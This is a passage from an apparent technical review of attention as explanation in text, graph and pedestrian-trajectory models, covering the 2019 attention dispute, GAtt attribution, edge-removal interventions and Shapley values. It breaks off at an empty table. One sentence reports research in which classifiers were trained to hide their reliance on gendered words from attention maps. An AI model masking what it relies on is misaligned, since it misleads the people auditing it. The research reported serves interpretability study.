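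The effect can reverse the order of two neighbours, so that the network gives the closer one less weight although the kernel gives that person more. In the case where the three bystanders are not linked to the pedestrian, adding a second neighbour 2 metres away who has no other links brings the pedestrian's total to 2.5. The neighbour at 1 metre then gets a weight of 0.22, and the one at 2 metres gets 0.26. In general, someone twice as far away gets more weight than the nearer person if the nearer person's total is more than four times theirs.

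The self-loop of 1 also makes the weights depend on the unit of length. If positions are in metres, two isolated people 1 metre apart each have a weight of 0.5 on their own features and 0.5 on the other person's. If the same positions are in centimetres, the kernel value falls from 1 to 0.01, and the weights become 0.99 and 0.01.

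## Experiments on attention as explanation in text models

The formulas don't show how closely a trained model's attention weights match what the model relies on. Researchers first tested this on text, in a dispute that began in 2019 and that papers on graph networks still cite. Magister and Liò (2026) review the dispute in *Concept Graph Convolutions* and conclude that attention needs careful treatment. They still use attention in the interpretable graph layer they design, and choose the static kind because they find a single ranking for all receivers easier to interpret.

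The text models in the dispute make their predictions from a weighted sum of word vectors. This is much like one agent's update in a graph layer, with words in place of neighbours.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained attention-based models to sort texts into two classes, answer questions about a passage, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. The texts included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes. In most of the models, a BiLSTM (one LSTM reading forwards and one backwards) encoded the text before the attention layer, so each word's vector also reflected the words around it.

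Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.43 for long film reviews, between 0.07 and 0.21 for posts about hockey and baseball, and −0.02 for one of the question-answering tasks. Leave-one-out gave similarly weak correlations. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79.

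Next they changed only the attention weights of the trained models. They shuffled the weights at random and, for each text, searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model had attended to "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was notes that the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few telling words decide those cases.

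The structure of these classifiers makes the result less surprising. With two classes, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t u_t\Big), \qquad u_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the vector of word $t$, $\theta$ holds the output layer's parameters, and the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each word thus casts a vote, $u_t$, and attention averages the votes. A prediction of 0.01 corresponds to an average vote of −4.6. If the BiLSTM has already spread the verdict on the review to every word, all the votes are close to −4.6 and any weights at all will give 0.01. The tolerance helps too, because every average below about −3.9 gives a prediction within 0.01 of the original. And a long film review has 179 words on average, which leaves 178 weights free to vary and only one number to preserve.

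### Removing the largest weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. Those vectors may already differ a great deal from the original words. The models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

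In models that weight whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted class for roughly 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Removing another sentence at random changed it less often, so the largest weight does carry information. But most predictions stayed the same without the top sentence, even though these models typically weight ten sentences or fewer, which is about the number of people in a pavement scene. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because the text is redundant, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

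They then removed items one at a time until the class changed, ordering them by either their attention weights or the gradients with respect to those weights. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the class with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order, or better.

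Attention also looked better when only one item was removed. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the largest attention weight changed the class more often than removing the item with the largest gradient. The product of weight and gradient did better than attention alone in all 24. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, also reports that methods combining attention with gradients generally outperform attention alone.

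### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, and its other layers learned to work with those weights. Imposing new weights by hand therefore tests a model that nobody trained, and choosing them separately for each text gives the search a lot of freedom. They also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

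For their first check, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the models with all attention weights held equal. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
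| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

For the last three tasks, equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news articles and the sports posts from the rest of their study because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

They also trained eight models from different random starting values. The attention weights stayed much the same from run to run on the single sentences, but varied widely on notes for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace's success in changing the weights on those notes therefore means less. However, if retraining changes the weights, they are poor evidence about which words matter in the text, though they may still describe one particular model.

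The fairest version of the adversarial test trains a whole second model, $a$, to imitate the first, $b$, while attending to different words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far apart the predictions are, and the second measures how far apart the attention weights are. Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it favors different attention. A single set of parameters now has to work for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter still found second models on all four remaining tasks with clearly different attention and F1 scores about as high as the originals. The attention differed less than in the text-by-text search, but the results still supported Jain and Wallace's basic claim under a fairer test.

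The adversarial weights were less useful outside their own model. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple network that processes each word separately and cannot learn its own attention weights. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.503 with the adversarial weights and 0.404 with equal weights. On long film reviews, it scored 0.700 with the adversarial weights and 0.863 with equal weights. The adversarial weights matched the originals only on anaemia. Ordinary training therefore tends to find weights that reflect something real about the texts. This does not make those weights faithful, because the adversarial model also predicts well with different weights.

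Changing the attention weights of a trained model tests their faithfulness, meaning whether the model's output depends on them, provided that the change does not push the inputs to later layers far outside the inputs they received in training. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights for this reason. Training an adversary tests whether an equally accurate model could have produced a different attention map.

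### Later work on text and language models

In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the dispute and found that whether attention counts as explanation depends on the task. They describe work by Vashishth and colleagues in which attention behaved like a simple gate when a model classified a single text, but altering the weights made performance considerably worse in translation and in comparing two sentences. Pedestrian prediction is probably closer to translation and sentence comparison, since each attention coefficient concerns a pair of people.

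The survey also cites *Order in the Court* (2021) against the correlation test. That paper found only slight agreement among established explanation methods, so disagreeing with the others is weak evidence against a method. This objection applies less to Jain and Wallace, whose gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. More worryingly, the survey reports that Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers to keep attention off gendered words while still relying on those words. Users who looked at the attention maps could wrongly conclude that the models were unbiased.

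The 2019 studies mostly covered small classifiers, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out. Newer studies of large language models also find raw attention unreliable, but they show that it can be corrected. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, removed random parts of a model's input and used the effects to learn how heavily to weight each attention head. The resulting combination of heads was about as accurate as methods that repeat the removals for every new text, which need several times as much computation. Simply averaging the heads was often quite inaccurate. Saving computation matters less in a crowd, because removing each of ten neighbours once takes only ten extra forecasts.

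Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct attention with geometry instead. Kobayashi and colleagues had multiplied each attention weight by the length of its vector. Contribution weights also count the vector's direction:

$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot \alpha_j v_j}{\|o\|^2}, \qquad o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the message from item $j$ and $o$ is the layer's output. The $c_j$ sum to one, and an item whose message opposes the output gets a negative value. Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the words that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. In four open language models with seven or eight billion parameters, raw attention was the worst guide to which words mattered, and contribution weights were the best.

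In the scene with three neighbours, the kernel weights give contributions of 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.2 for C, which shows that C pulls in the opposite direction from A and B. The attention coefficients give contributions of about −2.3, −5.0 and 8.3. These are large because the messages almost cancel, so each contribution is divided by a very small output. Contribution weights are therefore hard to interpret when neighbours pull in opposite directions.

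In newer language models, the first token draws attention much as the separator marker does in BERT. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), it often gets the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that its vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the effect to the rule that each token may attend only to earlier ones, which makes the first token visible to all the rest. This cause is absent in an agent graph, which has no first agent. But image models also lack this rule and still put excess attention on patches of background, so a trajectory predictor might put excess attention on a bystander.

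### From words to agents

Only tests on graph networks can settle how much of this applies to them, but some differences between words and agents favour attention. One is that an agent may have few weights. With three neighbours, only two weights can vary freely, since they sum to one. A forecast of 12 positions has 24 coordinates, so in general no other weights will reproduce it exactly. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted a similar pattern in text, where the question-answering task with the most open-ended output was hard to manipulate by shuffling.

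Different attention weights can still give the same forecast. For instance, if A and B walk in step and send identical messages, moving any amount of weight from one to the other does not change the forecast.

Forecasting positions also avoids the flat ends of the logistic function, where large changes in the sum barely change the output. A shift in the forecast can be measured directly as a distance, such as 10 centimetres. But because there is no class to flip, whoever runs a removal test has to decide how large a shift counts.

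The encoder makes the biggest difference. A BiLSTM mixes information across the words that attention then weights. In Social-BiGAT and STGAT, the first LSTM mixes information over time but reads only one person's movements, so the message from C to the first interaction layer is still about C. This resembles the text models without an encoder, in which attention did best. A second interaction layer brings back the mixing, but one or two layers mix far less than the dozens in a language model. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) notes that tokens in language models quickly lose their individual identity with depth.

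Because STGAT's second LSTM carries the effects of earlier interactions forward, setting C's coefficient to zero at the last observed step does not remove C's earlier influence. The pedestrian's own path may also already show a swerve around C, in which case removing C from the graph could leave the forecast almost unchanged even though C influenced the real pedestrian.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's checks also apply to kernels. A kernel passes the test with different random starts because its formula gives the same weights every time, although the backbone may learn to use them differently in each run. The equal-weights check is more demanding. It compares the model's error with that of a model retrained with the same weight for every neighbour instead of inverse distance. One kernel model has been tested this way, and the result is described below with the other accuracy tests. If the model forecasts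 just as well with equal weights, it may still need the neighbours, but weighting them by distance does not improve its forecasts.

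## Experiments on attention as explanation in graph networks

For several years, research on explaining graph networks used attention mainly as a baseline, and it usually performed worse than the new methods. More recent experiments suggest that this was partly because of how researchers interpreted the attention coefficients, but a better interpretation helps much more with the original attention layer than with GATv2. These experiments use citation networks, web pages, molecules and artificial graphs, usually to classify nodes or whole graphs, and none of them involves moving agents.

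### Averaged attention as a baseline

In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) explain one prediction at a time by giving each edge a number between 0 and 1 and adjusting the numbers until a small set of edges is enough to preserve the prediction. They used attention as a baseline, since an attention network already has a number on every edge. Each layer has its own coefficients, so they averaged them over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that later papers on graph explanation mostly used the same average.

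Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, tested such an average on molecules, where the right answer can often be computed. If a network has to decide whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, a good attribution should point to the ring's atoms. For each task they took 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent chemical groups, and checked whether each method ranked the right atoms above the rest. To score atoms by attention, they split each edge's coefficient equally between the two atoms it joins. They concluded that attention "performed poorly". The best methods worked backwards from the predicted label.

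Splitting the coefficient in half discards the direction of the message. In the scene with three neighbours, it would give half of C's 0.53 to C, who sends the message, and half to the pedestrian, who receives it. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues note that they tried only one way of turning attention into attribution and that others might do better. Most of the other methods also scored lower on the attention network than on the other architectures, so the network itself may have been hard to explain.

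Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, studied when attention finds the right nodes. They examined attention over nodes, which gives each node one weight for the whole graph instead of one per receiver, and designed simple reasoning tasks to control the conditions. Attention had almost no effect or did harm under typical conditions, but improved performance by more than 60% on some classification tasks under favourable ones. The favourable conditions were hard to meet in practice, and often required either very good initial attention parameters or direct training on which nodes matter. Datasets of pedestrian movement have no labels for which neighbours mattered, so a trajectory predictor has to learn its attention from forecast errors alone. The results of Knyazev and colleagues suggest that this may not be enough to find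 the right neighbours.

### Following a message through the layers

Shin and colleagues argue that averaging over layers misrepresents what the network computes. In their example, a two-layer network with one attention head makes a prediction for node 27, and node 40 is one of its neighbours. Node 40's message to node 27 has a coefficient of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The second-layer message goes straight into the prediction, so it counts as 0.25. The first-layer message reaches node 27 earlier and must then pass through node 27's self-loop in the second layer, which also has a coefficient of 0.25. The total is

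$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

Averaging would give 0.575, which is fairly close. The gap is larger for distant edges. Suppose the edge from node 70 to node 40 also had coefficients of 0.9 and 0.25. Its second-layer message ends at node 40, and no third layer carries it on to node 27, so it does not affect this prediction. Its first-layer message reaches node 27 through node 40 with a weight of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, but averaging would still give 0.575.

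Drawing every such route produces a computation tree. The node being predicted is at the root, its neighbours and the node itself are one level down, and each further layer of the network adds a level. Shin and colleagues' method, GAtt, finds every place where an edge occurs in the tree, multiplies its coefficient there by all the coefficients between it and the root, and adds up the results. For the edge that carries messages from $i$ to $j$, in a network with $L$ layers, its attribution for a prediction about node $v$ is

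$$\phi^{v}_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} P^{(m)}_{vj}\,\alpha^{(m)}_{ji}$$

Here $\alpha^{(m)}_{ji}$ is the coefficient that $j$ gives to $i$ in layer $m$. $P^{(m)}_{vj}$ is the sum, over all paths from $j$ to $v$ through the later layers, of the product of the coefficients along each path. No layers follow the last one, so there $P$ is 1 if $j$ is $v$ and 0 otherwise. The calculation needs no training and no extra runs of the network. It uses only coefficients, so it ignores the size and direction of the messages.

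To test GAtt, Shin and colleagues picked 100 nodes at random in each of seven datasets. For every edge that could affect a node, they changed that edge's attention and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the correlation between this fall and the edge's score, for two-layer networks with one attention head.

| Dataset | GAT, GAtt | GAT, averaged | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, averaged |
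|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed (citations) | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv (citations) | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell (web pages) | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas (web pages) | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

For the original layer, GAT, the improvement over averaging is large. Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" if the coefficients are read properly. The GATv2 results don't support so broad a claim. GAtt still beats averaging on GATv2, but on Cora its score accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the probability drop, compared with 72% for GAT. With three layers, none of the GATv2 correlations exceeds 0.17. Shin and colleagues also tried two versions of a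 third design, SuperGAT, on Cora, one of which uses the same kind of scoring function as Transformers. The correlations were between 0.12 and 0.17.

Shin and colleagues emphasize a different measure, whether the predicted class changes, and GAtt does well on it even for GATv2. If changing one edge flips the prediction on Cora and changing another doesn't, GAtt scores the first edge higher in 96% of pairs, compared with 62% for averaged attention. This statistic, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. But edges close to a node are probably the most likely to flip its class, and GAtt tends to score close edges higher whatever the attention weights are, because these edges occur more often in the tree and pass through fewer multiplications. Running GAtt with equal weights in place of the learned ones would show how much of the 96% comes from attention. Shin and colleagues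 didn't include this test. They compared GAtt with averaged attention, random scores and two simplified versions of GAtt, each of which uses either the learned weights or no weights. A forecast of positions has no class to flip, so for a trajectory predictor the correlation with the size of the change is the more relevant result.

They attribute the weaker GATv2 results to the original layer's static attention, which makes that layer's weights more predictable. If that is right, designers of trajectory predictors must choose between more faithful weights and a layer that can rank neighbours differently for two people in the same crowd.

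More attention heads can also weaken the match. With the heads averaged, GAtt's correlation for a three-layer GAT fell from 0.85 with one head to 0.60 with eight on Pubmed, and from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora.

### Setting a score to zero

In these tests, Shin and colleagues set an edge's score to zero before the softmax, which they call attention reduction. They did not remove the edge because that can produce a graph unlike anything in the training data. But, as with SGCN's deleted links, the neighbour still gets a nonzero weight after the softmax, and its size depends on the other scores.

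The three neighbours from the earlier scene show how much this matters. Adding a constant to all their scores leaves the coefficients as they were, but it changes what happens when C's score becomes zero:

| Scores of A, B and C | C's weight before | C's weight after its score is set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2, 11.0, 11.5 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 0.2, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| −9.8, −9.0, −8.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

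The intervention effectively removes C with the scores in the top row, but gives C all the attention with those in the bottom row. Real scores are unlikely to be so extreme, but any neighbour with a negative score gains weight from an intervention meant to reduce it. A neighbour whose score is already near zero barely changes, however large its coefficient. The correlations in the GAtt table therefore depend partly on whether a network's scores are positive, negative or near zero. This might explain some of the difference between GAT and GATv2, which compute their scores differently. Repeating the test with the edges removed would show whether it does.

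### One interaction layer

If a network has only one attention layer, the sum in the GAtt formula has a single term, $P$ is 1 for edges into the node being predicted, and the attribution is just the attention coefficient:

$$\phi^{v}_{iv} = \alpha_{vi}$$

When a trajectory predictor has only one interaction layer, averaging attention over layers gives the same number as GAtt. The predictor thus avoids the mistake that GAtt corrects, so GAtt can't improve its attention map, and the poor results of averaged attention in deeper networks are not evidence against that map. The predictor still has all the problems that a single layer can have. For example, messages can differ in size, and the agent's own features can affect the prediction without going through its neighbours.

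With two interaction layers and a graph that links everyone, C can influence the pedestrian directly or through A or B. GAtt scores each of those edges separately, so measuring C's total influence requires combining the scores of all the edges that leave C. The coefficient on the edge between C and the pedestrian covers only part of that influence. GAtt also has no term for the earlier interactions that STGAT's second LSTM carries forward.

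### Benchmarks with a known answer

Shin and colleagues also tested whether attention finds the right edges in two artificial graphs. BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues introduced with *GNNExplainer*, attaches 80 small house-shaped groups of nodes to a random graph. The network predicts which part of a house, if any, each node belongs to, and the expected explanation is the edges of the house. In Infection, a few of 5,000 nodes are infected. The network predicts how many steps separate each node from the nearest infected one, and the expected explanation is the path between them. The table gives the AUROC for three-layer networks.

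| Method | GAT, BA-Shapes | GAT, Infection | GATv2, BA-Shapes | GATv2, Infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Averaged attention | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Gradient | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| *GNNExplainer* | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

GAtt is at or near the top in every column, and these results are the best evidence that GATv2's coefficients contain usable information. Averaged attention did slightly worse than guessing for GATv2 on Infection. GATv2's attention map was less accurate than GAT's on that task, even though GATv2 classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly, compared with 92.7% for GAT.

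FastDnX explains a simpler network trained to imitate the original. It scored highest on BA-Shapes but close to chance on Infection with GATv2, so a good score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

A deeper problem with known answers is that they describe how a person would solve the task, and the network may solve it another way. Shin and colleagues noticed that on BA-Shapes GAtt concentrates on the edges nearest the node, even within a house, and connect this to a pitfall that Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer described in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). If a network can recognise the roof of a house from two or three edges, a faithful attribution will leave out the rest of the house, and the benchmark will count that as an error. Faber and colleagues, who created Infection, recommend scoring only nodes with a single shortest path to an infected node.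 If there were two such paths, the network could rely on either, and there would be no single correct answer to score against. Only 974 of the 5,000 nodes qualified for the three-layer GAT.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues produced the same kind of mismatch on purpose. They labelled each molecule by whether it contained one chemical group, but arranged the training data so that a second group accompanied it increasingly often. The networks learned to look for both. A faithful attribution should then highlight both groups, although only one determined the labels. A trajectory predictor could learn a similar shortcut if people who swerve usually have a companion beside them. Checking the map against neighbours marked by hand as "right" would then test whether it is plausible.

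### Deleting an edge and silencing its message

Most tests of faithfulness remove something and measure how the output changes. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, show that removing an edge can mean either deleting it from the graph and letting the network recompute every weight, or keeping the graph and all its weights and setting only the message on that edge to zero. These are the two ways of removing C compared earlier.

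Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two always agree if every layer meets two conditions. Adding a message of zero must not change the result, which is true of a sum but not of a mean, because the zero still counts in the number of messages. And the weight on each edge must not depend on which other edges exist. When the layer uses a sum but its weights do depend on other edges, the results for agent $i$ in the first layer differ by

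$$\Delta_i = \sum_{j\ \text{remaining}} \big(w_{ij}^{\text{after}} - w_{ij}^{\text{before}}\big)\,\psi(h_j)$$

The removed neighbour doesn't appear in this formula. The difference comes entirely from the remaining neighbours, because deletion changes their weights and silencing doesn't.

Nothing in the proof is specific to attention, so the same test applies to kernels. An inverse-distance weight depends only on where two people stand. When the weighted messages are simply added, the weight meets both conditions, and removing C has one well-defined effect. Dividing each weight by the total weight breaks the second condition, because the total depends on who else is there. The table shows the calculation for C, using the messages from the earlier example (+1 for walking east, −1 for west).

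| Neighbour weights | Change in the sum if C's message is silenced | Change if C's edge is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse distance, plain sum | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inverse distance, divided by the pedestrian's total | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Inverse distance, symmetric normalisation as in Social-STGCNN | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Attention | 0.53 | 1.06 |

With symmetric normalisation, removing C from the scene entirely gives a third value, 0.22, because C's absence also lowers the totals of A and B and so raises their weights. Models that keep Social-STGCNN's normalisation have this ambiguity, as do attention models. A plain sum avoids it but grows with the number of people nearby, which may be why designers like to normalise.

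Di Mauro and colleagues measured the largest output difference in small untrained networks. It was 0.72 for GATv2, 0.61 for GCN (a standard network with symmetric normalisation), 0.41 for a network that takes the mean, and exactly zero for two networks that use plain sums.

They then tested whether the choice of intervention matters in trained networks. They ranked edges with Integrated Gradients, which gradually turns edges on and adds up how strongly the output responds, and built one ranking for each intervention. They removed the top 10%, 20%, and so on up to 50% of edges in each ranking, using each intervention in turn. A ranking scores well if removing its top edges greatly lowers the output for the predicted class. They trained 40 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture.

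In 10 of the 11 usable combinations with GCN or GATv2, the intervention affected how the two rankings compared. In nine of them, each ranking beat the other under the intervention used to build it, so two researchers could correctly test the same rankings on the same network and disagree about which was better. In the nine control combinations, which used a network with plain sums, the two interventions agreed to within 0.00001.

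Eight of the 11 combinations used GCN, whose weights come from a fixed formula, and the other three used GATv2, all on molecules. The experiment is therefore better evidence about normalised kernels than about attention. It doesn't show that either intervention is the right one, and Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that it does. Deleting a link tests what the network would predict if the link did not exist, whereas silencing its message measures how much that message contributed to the calculation, given everything else. Deletion seems the more natural way to check whether a bystander affects a robot's forecast.

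The result also depended on how edges were removed. In one GCN combination, the effect appeared only when Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions of an edge together, not when they removed each separately. In a crowd, removing one direction would remove only C's influence on the pedestrian, while removing both would also remove the pedestrian's influence on C. They also ran *GNNExplainer* several times on the same graphs and found that the runs often ranked the edges quite differently, whereas attention coefficients stay the same each time one reads them from a trained network.

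### Stability under small changes

Other research has tested whether attention stays the same when the graph changes slightly. In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) added edges and new neighbours to a few nodes and found that both the attention and the predictions of ordinary networks could change greatly. On a dataset of photography products sold by Amazon, GAT's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.24.

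They propose a replacement, FGAI, whose attention has to meet four requirements:

- Its most heavily weighted neighbours are mostly the same as under ordinary attention.
- Those neighbours stay mostly the same when the attention weights change slightly.
- Its predictions are close to those of the ordinary network.
- Its predictions also stay close when the attention weights change slightly.

The training procedure turns each requirement into a penalty and searches for the small change to the graph that does the most damage. On the Amazon data, the resulting network's F1 score fell only from 0.87 to 0.86 when the graph changed, and its attention changed about a fifth as much as GAT's. Adding layer normalisation, a common way of rescaling features, made GAT's attention almost as stable, but its F1 score was only 0.44, so stable attention does not ensure accurate predictions.

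Hu and colleagues call the result faithful, but their definition takes the top neighbours of ordinary attention as its reference, not the neighbours the network relies on. If the two differ, FGAI will preserve the error and make it more stable. Their removal tests are more informative. On the unchanged graph, deleting edges with high attention lowered accuracy more than deleting edges with low attention in all the networks. After the attack, deleting low-attention edges raised the accuracy of ordinary GAT and GATv2, so those edges had been lowering it. With FGAI, deleting high-attention edges still lowered accuracy more.

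For trajectory predictors, the closest equivalent is a new person entering the scene. In a single attention layer, the newcomer takes a share of the weight but can't change the order of the people already there, because each score depends only on the two agents involved. The same is true of inverse-distance weights divided by their sum for each pedestrian. If someone appears half a metre away, A's weight drops from 0.57 to 0.27 but is still twice B's. In a deeper network, the newcomer also changes the features that later layers use to compute scores, so the order can change.

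### Networks that add up contributions

*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the trouble with using weights as explanations by restricting the rest of the network. Its model, HGNAN, works on hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes. It turns each feature of each neighbour into a separate number, multiplies it by a neighbour weight and adds the results. Only linear steps follow, so no later layer can discard or reverse a neighbour's contribution.

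One version computes its neighbour weights with a small attention network. On a dataset of 3D objects, removing the neighbour with the largest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour. However, the model gives most neighbours a weight of zero. For one object that Feng and colleagues examine, only 7 of 52 candidate neighbours have any weight. If those seven mattered equally, removing one of them would still have 52/7, or about 7.4, times the average effect of a random removal. For objects like that one, a good part of the ratio would come from which neighbours the model ignores, and the rest from the order of the remaining weights.

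Another version predicts missing reactions in a cell's metabolism. It replaces attention with a trained function of distance, measured in steps through the network of reactions. Each reaction's contribution is exactly its distance weight times a number computed from its own chemistry. In one of the metabolic networks, ignoring all the other reactions lowered the AUROC by 7.17 points. Removing the ten largest contributions lowered it by 4.70 points, and removing ten random ones had no measurable effect. The learned function gave adjacent reactions a negative weight, which weakened with distance and eventually became slightly positive. An inverse-distance kernel could not represent this pattern because its weights are always positive.

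## Removing agents from trajectory predictors

A trajectory predictor can give every neighbour a weight and still forecast using only each agent's own past path. The weights then cannot explain the forecast, because the neighbours do not influence it. Researchers can check for this by removing agents from the scene. On standard pedestrian data, removing every neighbour hardly changed the accuracy of several well-known predictors. Newer driving predictors do depend on surrounding agents, including some whose presence makes the forecasts worse.

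### Shapley values with two neighbours

Removing one neighbour at a time can miss an influence that two neighbours share. Suppose two friends walk side by side towards a pedestrian, who will have to step around them. The forecast for the pedestrian is off by 1.0 metre if the model's input includes neither friend, and by 0.5 metres if it includes one or both. Removing either friend alone leaves the error at 0.5 metres, so each seems irrelevant, although removing both doubles it.

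Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging each neighbour's effect on the error over all the orders in which the neighbours could join the scene. Whichever friend joins first lowers the error by 0.5 metres, and the other doesn't change it. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.25 metres.

Contributions can also be negative. Suppose the error is 1.0 metre with no neighbours, 0.6 with only A, 1.1 with only B and 0.8 with both:

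| Order of joining | Error removed by A (m) | Error removed by B (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The two values add up to 0.2, the total improvement from 1.0 to 0.8. B makes the forecast worse. An attention coefficient or an inverse-distance weight could not show this, since neither can be negative.

For $n$ neighbours, let $v(S)$ be the error when the model sees only the neighbours in the set $S$. The Shapley value of neighbour $i$ is then

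$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S) - v(S \cup \{i\})\big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of $S$, and no others, join before $i$. Every extra neighbour doubles the number of sets, so ten neighbours require 1,024 forecasts and 24 require almost 17 million. For large scenes, researchers average over a random sample of orders instead.

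These values describe the error, not the forecast itself. If a neighbour moves the forecast from 30 centimetres left of the true position to 30 centimetres right of it, the forecast changes by 60 centimetres but the error stays the same.

### Pedestrians and basketball players

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to find out what published predictors rely on. They removed a neighbour by deleting its edge to the target, rather than keeping the edge and suppressing its message. They measured the contribution of the target's own past by comparing it with a stationary path. *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (2024) later adopted the same stationary baseline.

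Makansi and colleagues tested models that handle neighbours differently. Social-STGCNN uses the inverse-distance kernel, and PECNet uses attention. Trajectron++ merges all neighbours of the same type, such as all pedestrians, before linking them to the target, so it has no separate weight for each person. The team therefore built Trajectron++Edge, a variant that learns a separate edge for every neighbour.

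The experiments used three standard datasets: ETH-UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset (people and vehicles on a university campus) and nuScenes (driving in Boston and Singapore). For contrast, they also used SportVU, which tracks the ten players and the ball in professional basketball games.

They recorded the most helpful neighbour's contribution in each scene and averaged it over scenes. They also inserted a random agent from another time or scene, who could not have influenced the target. On the three standard datasets, the most helpful real neighbour contributed almost nothing, about as much as the random agent. This comparison was biased towards the real neighbours, because it used the best of several real neighbours but only one random agent. On SportVU, the most helpful neighbour contributed clearly more than a random agent.

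They also removed all neighbours at once. Each cell below gives the error with neighbours, then without them. Units differ between datasets and models, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable.

| Model | Dataset | minADE, with → without | minFDE, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
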